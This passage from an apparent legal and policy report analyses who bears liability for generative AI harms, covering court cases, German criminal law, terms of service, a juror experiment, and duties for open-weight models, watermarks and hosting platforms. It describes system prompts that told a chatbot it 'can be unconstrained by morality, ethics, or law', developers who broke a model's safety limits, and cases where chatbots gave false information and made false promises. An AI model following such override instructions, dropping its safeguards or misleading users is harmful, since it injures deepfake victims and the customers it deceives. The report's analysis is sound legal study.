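| **Shanghai, Medusa (2025)** | Pictures from a model that a user had trained | Not liable | Liable, 50,000 yuan |
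| **Munich, GEMA v. OpenAI (2025)** | Song lyrics | Liable | Not sued |
| **Georgia, Walters v. OpenAI (2025)** | False accusation of embezzlement | Not liable | Not sued |
| **Hangzhou, chatbot error** | False information about a university | Not liable | Brought the claim |
| **Shanghai, AlienChat** | Sexual conversations | Prison for two developers, under appeal | Not charged |
| **Yuyao (2026)** | Sexual images | Prison for six developers | Not among the defendants |

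Most claimants sued only the provider, which usually has more money, so these judgments don't mean that the users did nothing wrong.

### Who controlled the output?

GEMA, a German society that licenses music for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to short requests. OpenAI argued that whoever types the request is responsible for the result. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data and built and run the models, while the simple prompts had hardly shaped the wording. The court also found that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics. OpenAI could appeal, so German law on this point is not settled. By the same reasoning, a user who works hard to make a model copy something should carry more of the responsibility.

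In the Shanghai case, the user supplied the protected work, images of Medusa, the heroine of the Chinese fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*. According to news reports collected in the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement*, the user, surnamed Li, took more than twenty screenshots of her from the animated version. Li used them on an AI platform to train a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an image model a new subject, and then published it there. Anyone on the platform could then make pictures of Medusa by typing a prompt. The court found that Li had acted for commercial purposes and awarded the copyright owner 30,000 yuan for losses and 20,000 for costs. The platform had not chosen the screenshots, trained the LoRA or published it.

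A company can control an output without having trained the model. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, summarize the Guangzhou case, in which a website produced pictures of Ultraman when users typed his name. The company running the site had connected it to another firm's model. The court still held the company liable and ordered it to block the relevant keywords, which it could do without changing the model.

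China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, has since issued general guidance in its Opinions on AI disputes of 7 September 2026. The court tells judges in copyright cases to consider the type of service, the source of the training data, each party's part in the result, the precautions taken and the profits. Liability should match a party's control and duty of care. Under the Opinions, a copyright owner must show that the AI system produced the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then provide evidence about its training data and how the model works, because outsiders can't obtain it. A user who knew or should have known the earlier work, and has no defense such as fair use, also infringes.

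In the United States, who created the content matters even more, because Section 230 shields services only from claims over other people's content. A company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content gets no protection. A chatbot company can argue that the substance came from the user's prompt and from training data written by other people. That argument is plausible when the chatbot quotes a newspaper article, but weak when it invents an accusation.

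No American appeals court appears to have settled whether Section 230 protects generated text. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute does not cover composing new content. AI companies have passed up chances to test the question. OpenAI did not use the defense against Walters, nor did Character.AI when it first asked a Florida court to dismiss a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Even if Section 230 does protect generated text, it doesn't apply to copyright claims or federal crimes.

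### What did the provider know, and how did it respond?

The platforms in the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases both let users train and share add-ons, and each court agreed that the platform had not itself copied the character. The Hangzhou court still held its platform liable for helping users do so, because Ultraman is so famous that the platform should have noticed, and because it displayed the Ultraman models prominently and earned money from memberships. The Shanghai platform reviewed models before publication and accepted complaints. After it was sued, it removed every Medusa model, added keywords to its filter and informed its overseas platform.

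The Shanghai ruling is rather generous to the platform. The platform's review had let the Medusa model through, even though the site had a section for anime, and the platform removed the models only after the owner went to court. Cheng Nian, a lawyer quoted in the reports, warns that a platform might lose this protection if it opens a section for a particular character, because it would then be steering users toward the infringing output. The ruling also had limited practical effect. A reporter who searched the next day found plenty of AI-made videos based on the series.

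American copyright law is now more lenient toward companies that merely know about their customers' infringement. In *Cox v. Sony*, music companies won a billion-dollar verdict against the internet provider Cox because it kept serving customers it knew to be pirating songs. An appeals court threw out the damages but left Cox liable. In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the liability finding as well, holding that a company is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. Under the ruling, a claimant can prove this intent only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

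The platform in Hangzhou would therefore have a much better chance in an American court, unless its prominent display of Ultraman models counted as encouragement. A general image generator would be even safer. However, *Cox* concerned a company that only carried data. A copyright owner can still argue that an AI provider makes the infringing copy itself, in which case intent doesn't matter. When Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025, they argued both that it made infringing copies itself and that it was liable for its users' infringement.

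### Who is liable when a chatbot gets a fact wrong?

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. It replied that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group, although the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025 on three independent grounds:

- The journalist could not reasonably have taken the reply as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could make mistakes, and he soon established that the claim was false.
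- Walters could not show that OpenAI had been careless, let alone that it knew of the falsehood, which he needed to prove as a public figure.
- He had suffered no loss. The journalist never published the claim.

The ruling in Walters v. OpenAI protects providers less than it seems to. A private individual has to prove less than a public figure does, and a job applicant suffers a real loss if an employer believes a false accusation about them and turns them down. The case would also look different if Walters had complained to OpenAI and ChatGPT had kept repeating the story.

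*Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, by the lawyers 宋 and 王 (2026), describes a case in which a Chinese court reached a similar result. A man named Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he corrected it, its replies maintained that the information was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court held that a chatbot can't make promises on its company's behalf. It treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove fault. The company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them, and Liang had not shown any loss.

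Warnings help less when a business uses a chatbot to inform customers about its own services. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Air Canada knew its fare rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them. The provider of a general chatbot would find this harder, because its chatbot has to answer questions about almost everything.

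According to the Supreme People's Court, if a model generates content that harms someone's reputation or privacy, the provider must act promptly once it receives a complaint, for instance by stopping the model from producing that content, or it becomes liable. Users who maliciously prompt a model to produce such content are liable themselves. The provider shares their liability only if it ignored a complaint, and the measures expected of it in these cases include blocking the prompts. The victim of a sexual deepfake can also ask for an injunction against the user, the platform and the AI provider without waiting for a lawsuit to end.

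This rule is easy for honest providers to follow, but it leaves the first victim without compensation from a provider that acts promptly. Courts have not cleared providers in every such case. In its account of drafting the Opinions, the Supreme People's Court contrasts Liang's case with one in which judges held a provider liable after its AI invented criminal charges against someone.

### Intent and profit in the Chinese criminal cases

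The developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot, actively enabled its misuse. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that two people launched the app in May 2023 and connected it to foreign language models without a security assessment. Their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's message, stated that explicit sexual content "is allowed" and that the model "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The trial court in Shanghai treated this wording as proof of intent. The developers reviewed the characters' background stories but not the conversations. The app also ranked popular content and offered rewards. By April 2024, when police arrested the developers, it had collected more than 3 million yuan (about $430,000) from 24,000 paying users.

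The court relied on a sample of 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users. It found 3,618 of them obscene, or 29%, and 141 of the 150 users had at least one. This is good evidence that paying customers commonly received such content. It is weaker evidence about the service as a whole, because the sample left out the 92,000 registered users who had not paid. It also doesn't show why the chats became sexual. The developers say they only wanted livelier and more emotional conversations. One defense lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, told the South China Morning Post that the foreign models already tended toward sexual replies and that users had steered the chats in that direction.

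An experiment could help distinguish between these explanations. If the original model gave obscene replies to 25% of the same messages, the developers' instructions would have made little difference, but a rate of 2% would support the conviction. The defense has asked for tests of the prompts. In January 2026 the appeal court adjourned the case to hear from technical experts, and it appears not to have ruled by early December.

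The trial court sentenced one developer to four years and the other to 18 months. Prosecutors had charged them with disseminating obscene material, but the court convicted them of producing it, which fits private conversations better. In the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, the law professor Yan Erpeng objects that developers at most help users, and that punishing helpers is questionable when nobody has charged the users. Treating the developers as producers avoids this difficulty, since a producer can be guilty even if the customer has committed no crime. But the outcome then depends heavily on how much the developers shaped the replies.

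The evidence of control was stronger in Yuyao, a city in Zhejiang province. 新华网 reports that a former programmer at a large games company recruited five others to copy a foreign sex chatbot. They broke the safety limits of an existing model and launched the service on an overseas platform in January 2025. Users chose a character, chatted with it, and paid for pictures with credits. The defendants argued that users had selected the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built for this purpose. It sentenced the six to between 37 and 46 months in prison, and none of them appealed.

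The Yuyao service earned only about 170,000 yuan, roughly one eighteenth of AlienChat's income, yet its six developers all received longer sentences than AlienChat's second developer. Profit was a condition for conviction in both cases, but its size didn't determine the punishment. The number of pictures didn't determine it either. The Yuyao service produced more than 370,000 still images, and examiners found that over 9,000 of a random sample of 12,500 were obscene. Under a 2004 judicial interpretation, 5,000 obscene pictures made for profit can be enough for a sentence of at least ten years. The presiding judge, Zhu Zhanglin, explained that AI can easily produce pictures in bulk, so courts should discount the totals and consider how widely the pictures spread.

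Chinese courts also convict people who misuse AI tools for their own business. MLex's *China hands down criminal sentences for copyright infringement involving generative AI* (2025) reports that a Beijing court convicted an e-commerce company and several individuals of copyright infringement that generative AI had made easier. This case and the arrests of users for making deepfakes suggest that prosecutors pursue developers mainly when the unlawful output is the product they sell.

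### When would German law make a provider a criminal?

Most providers don't sell unlawful content, but some of their users create it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines how German law would treat a provider if a user generated child sexual abuse material. Public prosecutors and legal scholars assessed invented scenarios separately, then resolved their disagreements. The first scenario involved a general image model that anyone can download, and the others changed one feature at a time.

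The user who deliberately makes the image is the main offender. The provider can be guilty of aiding that offense, but only with intent, since carelessness is not a crime here. "Conditional" intent is enough, which roughly means recognizing the danger and accepting it. German criminal law applies only to human beings, so the defendant would be an independent developer, a researcher or the person legally responsible for a company, not the company itself or its ordinary programmers.

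| Factor | Liability less likely | Liability more likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards** | State of the art when the user gets access | Missing or outdated |
| **Stated purpose** | No mention of nudity | Nudity; intent is clear if the purpose is abuse material |
| **Place in the chain** | Someone else modified the model later | The defendant made the last change |
| **Knowledge** | The provider can't see how people use the model | The provider learns of abuse and does nothing |
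| **Stored images** | The provider removes them as soon as it finds out | The provider knowingly keeps them |
| **Sharing and selling** | The service offers neither | The provider knowingly lets users share the images, or sells them as data |
| **Expertise** | The defendant could believe that no misuse would occur | An expert would have expected misuse |

Whether the provider or the user is responsible depends most on the provider's safeguards, which have to be up to date when the user gets access. That means at every request for an online service and at the time of download for a downloaded model. Safeguards that were adequate when a researcher published a model in 2024 may therefore be outdated when someone downloads it in 2026.

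Terms of use that forbid abuse material don't shield the provider from liability, and a prosecutor might even use them to show that the provider foresaw the danger. The risk assessments that the AI Act requires from some providers could be used in the same way. This gives providers an awkward incentive not to write risks down. The legal risk should be small for a provider that records a problem and then installs good safeguards, but it is real for one that identifies a problem and decides that solving it would cost too much.

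Moving the server abroad doesn't protect the provider either, since German prosecutors can pursue this offense even if it happened in another country and involved no Germans. Limiting a model to cartoons reduces the provider's risk but doesn't remove it. A user who makes an unrealistic image and doesn't plan to spread it commits no offense under German law, but the provider usually can't know the user's plans. If the provider sells conversation histories that it knows contain abuse material, it could become a main offender by distributing them.

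Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider, so their analysis is a prediction by a small group of experts, and others might disagree. Germany has a cautionary precedent from the early internet. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers could reach child abuse material through the service. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year, but providers had no legal certainty until a 2007 law.

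### Can a provider pass the responsibility on by contract?

Providers try to settle the question in their terms of service. For *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), two annotators checked the consumer terms of six chatbots in November 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat. All six made the user solely responsible for inputs and outputs, and no company accepted liability for either. All the companies reserved the right to suspend users who broke the rules, and none promised accurate results.

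Pandit and colleagues think users can't fulfill these responsibilities because they can't inspect the model, the hidden instructions that companies add to their prompts, or the filters. Users can only rephrase a request and hope for a better result. This criticism is convincing for accidental copying, for the reasons Cohen gives, but much weaker for someone who asks for a fake nude of a classmate and knows what the result will be.

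A provider's terms cannot take away the claims of people who never agreed to them, such as GEMA's songwriters and Walters in their cases against OpenAI. At most, the terms let the provider try to recover the money from the user afterwards. EU law also protects consumers from terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance to their disadvantage. Pandit and colleagues argue that the chatbots' terms may fail this test, though a court would have to decide. A European customer of DeepSeek would face an additional obstacle, because the company's terms apply only Chinese law and send disputes to China. Terms can still influence a case by warning users, as OpenAI's did in the case Walters brought.

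Business customers have more protection. The promises to cover copyright claims that Cohen discusses apply to certain paying customers of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft requires them to leave its filters on, and the companies generally exclude customers who set out to infringe. An advertising agency with a business contract may therefore pay nothing for an accidental copy, while a freelance illustrator with a consumer account bears the whole risk. The copyright owner can still sue either of them, since the promise only determines who ultimately pays. It also doesn't help victims of defamation or deepfakes.

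### How would jurors divide the fault?

Judges decided all the civil cases above, but in the United States many such cases go to a jury. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues published an online experiment testing how ordinary people divide the fault. 199 Americans each read two of four stories in which someone used an AI system and another person was harmed. In one, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later revealed long passages to strangers. In all four stories, nobody who could be sued had meant to cause the harm.

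The participants answered in three rounds. They first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three. In the last round, they learned how their percentages would translate into money and could change the percentages.

In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI system itself in at least one story. The second round removed the AI system as an option and was meant to show who would take on its share of the blame. One participant had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. If the company answered for its own product, it would take on the AI system's 15% and its share would rise to 55%. If the participant scaled up the other shares in proportion, the victim would get about 12%, the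 company 47% and the user 41%. The participant instead assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company's share fell when the AI system was removed.

Such shifts were fairly common. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system (73%), the victim or the user took over some of the blame. In 26 of 95 answers (27%), the victim or the user received noticeably more blame than simple scaling would give. The 27% figure is the better measure of bias against victims and users, because simple scaling doesn't favor any party. Even 27% may be too high, because every participant lost the option of blaming the AI system, which left no comparison group to show how many would have changed their minds anyway.

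The third round tested whether jurors adjust their findings to help the victim. Some American states have thresholds, such as a rule that victims who are at least 50% at fault receive nothing. Participants who learned of such a rule crossed its threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only of rules without thresholds. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the rules raised the share of answers on the victim's side of a threshold by about 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6. For one rule, the data are compatible with an effect of almost 15 points. A few answers looked suspicious, including one in which a participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which it would have to pay for everything, and justified this with an assumption not in the story.

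The participants were not typical jurors. All had a university degree and had completed at least 100 online studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. They didn't discuss the case with each other or hear lawyers argue it. The stories involved accidents, so the experiment doesn't show how a jury would treat an app that makes intimate deepfakes.

Nguyen and colleagues propose "joint and several" liability for companies and users who handle generative AI carelessly, which means that the victim can collect the full award from either. If a victim lost $100,000 and fault were divided as one participant chose, with 25% assigned to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, the award would be $75,000. If the user had no money and each defendant owed only its own share, the victim would receive $30,000 from the company. Under joint and several liability, the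 company would pay all $75,000. Victims would still lose money when jurors blame them, and a company that is 1% at fault could have to pay for nearly the entire loss, which would give it another reason to refuse lawful requests.

The EU is about to apply a similar principle to defective products. Its new product liability rules cover software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove carelessness and can claim the full amount from any liable company. Their compensation isn't reduced if a third party, such as another user, also contributed to the harm. The rules cover injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A girl who becomes ill after someone makes a deepfake of her might have a claim against the provider if she can show that its product was defective, but a songwriter or a defamed radio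 host would still have to rely on other laws.

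## What happens to each kind of duty when anyone can download the model?

In most of the court cases, the provider ran the model on its own computers and could change it, filter it or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the trained parameters, or weights, usually through a hosting platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai. Anyone can then run the model on their own machine, change how it behaves and remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see nor undo this.

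### Labels

Separate software adds signed metadata after the model has produced a picture. A developer can publish that software along with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Developers can build a watermark into the model itself, however, by training an image model to produce the mark.

Watermarks of this kind have not lasted well. In 2024 Hu and colleagues removed one that Meta's researchers had built into an image model, with no visible loss of quality. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) tested watermarks for text models against changes that people routinely make to downloaded models, such as compressing them, merging two of them or training them further. The existing methods did not reliably survive these changes, so people can remove a watermark without meaning to.

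A watermark fixed in the weights also tends to carry the same message in every picture, so it can identify the model but not the time of creation or the unique identifier that California requires. An investigator couldn't use it to find an account either, because a person who runs a model at home doesn't need one.

A company that builds an app on the model can add both layers of marking again. Social networks can't use marks to identify AI-generated files that have none, so the best remaining option may be to label authentic recordings instead, as California will require of new cameras and phones from 2028.

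### Filters

A provider that runs its own service can check each request and output, and improve its filter whenever users find a way around it. A developer that publishes weights can do none of this and has to rely on what the model has or hasn't learned.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained language model gives weak protection. Che and colleagues (2025) tested methods for doing this and found that just 16 steps of further training could undo even the best of them.

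Leaving the material out of the training data works much better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons before training a set of language models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts and performed normally on other subjects. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

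This result probably doesn't carry over to intimate deepfakes. Lawful pictures of naked adults are easy to find, unlike detailed texts about pathogens, so other people can train an image model on what its developer left out. Users may also reject the filtered model. When Stability AI removed most nudity from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, many users complained and some stayed with the older version. The company relaxed its filter in the next release, about two weeks later.

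Developers can stop offering an old version once better safeguards exist, although copies that people already have will keep working. Under Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' reading of German criminal law, safeguards are judged at the time of each download, which gives developers a reason to withdraw the old version.

### Identity checks

A developer can check who people are before letting them download a model. Meta tried a version of this in February 2023, when it gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access. Someone posted the weights publicly about a week later.

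Even without a leak, the identity check records who downloaded the model, not what they made with it. Lawmakers can require hosting platforms, payment companies and cloud companies that rent out processors to identify their customers, but a user with a good gaming computer may need none of these services after the download. The evidence is then on the user's own device instead of in the provider's logs. Police can search that device only once they have a suspect, and the identity check was mainly meant to help them find one.

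### An app built on an open model still has a provider

The boy in the school example uses an app rather than running a model himself. The company behind the app can label, filter and verify regardless of whether it trained the model or downloaded it for free. Most of the duties therefore still apply when people use a service, although the company providing it may be hard to find.

The EU's AI Act follows this logic. It exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but not from its prohibitions or the transparency duties in Article 50. But the marking duty applies to AI systems, meaning products that people can use, and a set of weights may be only a component of one. The European Commission accepts that the duty does not directly bind companies that supply only a model. These companies can sign the code of practice voluntarily, which the Commission expects could help companies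 that build products on their models.

A start-up that turns downloaded weights into an image app must mark the app's images as AI-generated. Someone who runs the same weights at home for private purposes has no such duty, and the developer who published the weights may not have one either.

### Who answers for a modified model?

The AI Act has a second set of duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggested that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

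Few modifications come close to the threshold. Suppose training the original model took 10²⁴ calculations, making the threshold about 3.3 × 10²³. Training a LoRA, the kind of small add-on used in the Medusa case, can take a quarter of an hour on a home computer. At 10¹⁴ calculations per second, that amounts to 9 × 10¹⁶ calculations, and the threshold is nearly 4 million times higher. A person could therefore make a model imitate a particular actress, or remove all its safeguards, without becoming its provider under this test.

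*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) proposes combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether a change to a model creates or increases a risk. An add-on that makes a harmless image model produce nudes could then count as a substantial change, even if it took little computing. The paper would apply the same test to product liability, so that whoever becomes the new provider also becomes the new manufacturer. Small companies would get simpler compliance procedures but remain fully liable.

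They also recommend keeping a copy of the original model. If a modified chatbot falsely accuses a professor of a crime, experts can put the same question to the original. If the original answers correctly, the fault probably lies in the modification. This comparison is useful between two companies with a contract, but it understates the original developer's responsibility when the harmful change is easy to foresee. An image model can refuse every request for a nude when its developer publishes it and produce them an hour later, after someone modifies it. A fair test would also measure how easily others can change the model.

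Volunteers face less risk under the EU's new product liability rules, which exclude free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

### California gives up forced revocation

California first tried to control modified models through the license. If a provider knew that a licensee had disabled the marks, the original AI Transparency Act required it to revoke the license within 96 hours, according to National Law Review's *California’s Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026). Drafts of SB 1000 kept this duty but shortened the deadline to 72 hours.

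GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-sharing site, opposed this along with Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. They argued that open-source licenses are perpetual and irrevocable, so a developer can't revoke one user's license. They also argued that revocation was unnecessary because the law already covers anyone who modifies a system and offers it to the public. They preferred the EU's code of practice, which GitHub said accepts documentation that tells later users about good practice.

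Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, called this misdirection. The article makes three main points:

- The widely used AI systems in question are not open source at all, and GitHub named none that the law had stopped anyone from distributing.
- Permissive licenses such as MIT let people who pass on the software add terms of their own, which could include California's.
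- The GPL, a stricter license that requires people to share their changes on the same terms, already ends when someone violates it. It also tells people who can't satisfy both the license and another legal obligation to stop distributing.

The first point is too sweeping. Black Forest Labs has published the weights of one of its image models, FLUX.1 [schnell], under the Apache license, which grants an "irrevocable" copyright license. The training data are not public, so purists can deny that the model is open source, but the license creates the revocation problem either way. The second point helps more with future releases than with copies that people already have. The GPL resolves a conflict by requiring distribution to stop, which is what the coalition feared.

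WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people document human rights abuses on video, defended mandatory termination. It argued that the provider's compliance protects nobody once a licensee has removed the marks, and that ending the license is then the only way to stop the licensee. It also warned that a mix of marked and unmarked AI content would lead the public to distrust marks altogether.

The legislature compromised on a final text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), that lets a provider either end the license or send a notice, with a report to the attorney general if the licensee ignores it. Morrison Foerster says this replaced the old revocation rule. A developer that has granted an irrevocable license can therefore comply by sending notices.

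A company with a known address probably has more to fear from an attorney general than from a small developer that can't afford a lawsuit. But the duty begins only when the provider knows that an "identifiable" licensee has disabled the marks, and an anonymous person who downloads a model is usually not identifiable. California's new ban on deleting digital watermarks, which the Governor announced the same day, may not close this gap, because a model modified so that it never adds a watermark leaves nothing to delete.

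### What must hosting platforms do in January?

From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" in California a generative system that does not embed the required labels, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). A hosting platform is any website or application that lets Californians download a system's source code or weights, whether or not they pay. The definition covers Hugging Face and GitHub and, because it sets no minimum size, perhaps also a university's download page.

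SB 1000 did not amend this sentence, but it removed the million-user threshold, which extended the sentence's effect to almost every publicly accessible image, video or audio generator, including one that a student has adapted and uploaded. Legislative staff noted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) that people had exploited open-source models to make nudify tools cheaper and easier to use, which is one argument for covering small developers.

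It is unclear how a host should check whether a model complies. A file of weights produces no metadata until someone runs it with other software, so the same model can comply in one program and fail in another. Much also depends on how courts read the law's qualification about technical feasibility. If they read it generously, a developer may only have to add a mark that later users can remove, and hosts can keep most of their models online. If they read it strictly, hosting most open image generators could become illegal in California. The generous reading seems more likely, because the legislature kept detailed rules for licensees who modify a system, and those rules make little sense if licensees can't lawfully obtain such systems.

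The clause that counts each day as a separate $5,000 violation names providers, large platforms and device makers but not hosts. If each unlawful model counted as a single violation, a host that knowingly offered 1,000 of them would owe $5 million.

Hosts can also challenge the rule under Section 230 by arguing that model weights uploaded by a user are no different from a post. A Section 230 challenge defeated California's election law for platforms, but no court appears to have decided whether the statute covers uploaded weights.

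The hosts' most visible preparation so far has been the coalition's lobbying, which concerned licenses and did not change the hosting rule. By early December, neither Hugging Face nor GitHub appeared to have announced how it would check models. The cheapest method would be to ask everyone who uploads a model to declare that the model adds labels. This would help a host show that it did not know of violations, but would also discourage it from testing whether the declarations are true.

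### China regulates services, Britain the purpose of a model

China's Interim Measures for generative AI cover services offered to the public in China. They exclude organizations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service, so publishing weights for research does not by itself require a laboratory to register them, but a company that puts the same model into a public chatbot must register. Regulators still have some power over open distribution. The 2026 campaign removed nine open-source datasets, and the labeling rules forbid anyone to supply tools for removing labels, which might cover a model modified for that purpose.

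Britain's offense on generators of child sexual abuse images depends on what someone made the model for. It covers possession as well as making and supply, but had no start date as of July 2026. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, reported in 2024 that offenders were sharing models adapted to depict particular victims. Because possession is enough, police who find such a model on a computer would not have to prove who adapted it or find a picture it produced.

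The British offense on generators of intimate images of adults does not cover possession, so someone who downloads a nudify model commits no crime under it until they adapt the model or pass it on. Neither offense is likely to apply to the developer of a general image model that other people misuse. A LoRA that reproduces an actress's face is a harder case because it can make ordinary portraits as well as sexual images. A court would have to look at how its maker described and advertised it.

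| | Developer who publishes weights | Person who modifies and republishes | Hosting platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | Must mark outputs if it supplies a usable system; no direct marking duty for a bare model | Same; duties for general-purpose models only after a very large change | Must act on notices of illegal content |
| **California** | Must embed labels where feasible | Probably the same; must repair or stop after a notice | May not knowingly offer unlabeled systems from January 2027 |
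| **China** | Few duties unless it also offers a public service | Same | May have to remove material in campaigns |
| **United Kingdom** | Commits an offense if it made the model for intimate images or, once in force, child abuse images | Same | Supplying such a model can be an offense |

### What has already disappeared from the platforms

Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate real people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Of the people they imitated, 96% were women, from film stars to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the models' descriptions indicated that they were intended for making sexual images, though not every download led to one.

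Platforms and developers have since withdrawn some models and blocked some countries:

| Date | What happened | Apparent reason | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2024** | The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face | None given | Others uploaded copies |
| **September 2024** | Meta's license withheld its new image-reading Llama models from people and companies based in the EU | European regulation, chiefly data protection | The files still circulated |
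| **May 2025** | Civitai banned models of real people | New laws and payment companies | More than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face |
| **July 2025** | Civitai blocked visitors from the UK | The Online Safety Act | The site stayed open elsewhere |

Pressure from payment companies, rather than from a regulator, was the clearest cause of Civitai's ban on AI models of real people. In May 2025 Civitai's card processor stopped serving the site because it allowed explicit AI-made content. Civitai announced the ban the same week, citing the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the AI Act as well as the conditions of the payment companies it hoped to work with. A website that can't take card payments loses income immediately, while an investigation by Ofcom or the European Commission can take more than a year.

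The ban had a limited effect on supply. *404 Media* reported that by July 2025 users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, under names that made them hard to find by searching. In January 2026 *MIT Technology Review* found that some old requests for deepfakes, and models made in response, were still on Civitai. Similarly, *Wired* found in January 2025 that GitHub hosted source code for more than a dozen programs for making explicit deepfakes, although the company had already removed others. Still, a model that is hard to find probably gets fewer downloads from curious beginners, even if determined users have kept copies.

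Meta's decision is weaker evidence about the duties compared here. Its dispute with European regulators was mainly about training on personal data, and the models in question took images as input but did not generate them. Tencent's licenses for several models exclude the EU, the UK and South Korea but contain no explanation for the exclusion.

Other effects are still predictions. The open-source coalition expected forced revocation to create uncertainty for everyone who builds on shared software, but the legislature dropped that rule before anyone could observe the effect. Hosts could respond to the January deadline by blocking California or refusing image models from unknown developers, but none of the large ones appears to have done either yet.

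### Do provider duties favor large closed services?

Filters cost much more per request for a small provider. The €500,000 filter in the economics example cost five cents per request. If a volunteer had to buy the same filter for a service that handled 10,000 requests, it would cost €50 per request, and the volunteer would shut the service down. Services that keep their models private could then raise prices, and researchers, artists and small companies would lose models that they can inspect and adapt. A duty to keep a published model from ever producing unlawful images would be even worse, because no developer knows how to meet it.

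The argument is much weaker for labels. Developers can sign metadata with free software, and SB 1000 lets a provider meet its duty to offer a verification tool by linking to someone else's. Some of the companies making the argument also have a financial interest in it. Hugging Face and GitHub earn their income from hosting, and Black Forest Labs sells access to its models.

An exemption for open models has its own drawbacks. In the economics example, the filter stopped being worthwhile once about 88% of the users it blocked got the same picture elsewhere. A free model without filters is an obvious alternative for those users, and app builders would have a reason to choose it if doing so freed them from duties that apply to a closed competitor. The Grok episode suggests that most casual users won't go to much trouble, but a nudify app spares them the trouble by running the open model for them.

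So it matters who gets the exemption. Exempting a developer who publishes a general model from duties to add labels and filters loses little, because later users can remove them anyway. But the developer should still have to take precautions that last, such as cleaning the training data. Exempting the apps built on the model would defeat the purpose of the duties, because most inexperienced users reach the model through those apps. Models made to imitate a particular person without consent should not be exempt either. Hosts can enforce that rule fairly easily by removing a model when the person complains, without judging how others might use a general model.

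### When only the user is left

Suppose a man downloads a general image model, adapts it at home with photographs of a colleague and makes sexual pictures of her. No company sees his request, checks his age or labels the pictures. The developer published a lawful model, and the host stored a file that broke no rule. If he posts the pictures, a social network can remove them and the police have a post to trace. Until then, only a law that applies to him can have any effect.

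The countries' laws differ most at this point. British and South Korean law already applies to him, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the minimum rules in the EU's 2024 directive do not. Even in Britain and South Korea, the police are unlikely to learn of pictures he keeps to himself.

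## How should duties be divided for the most capable models?

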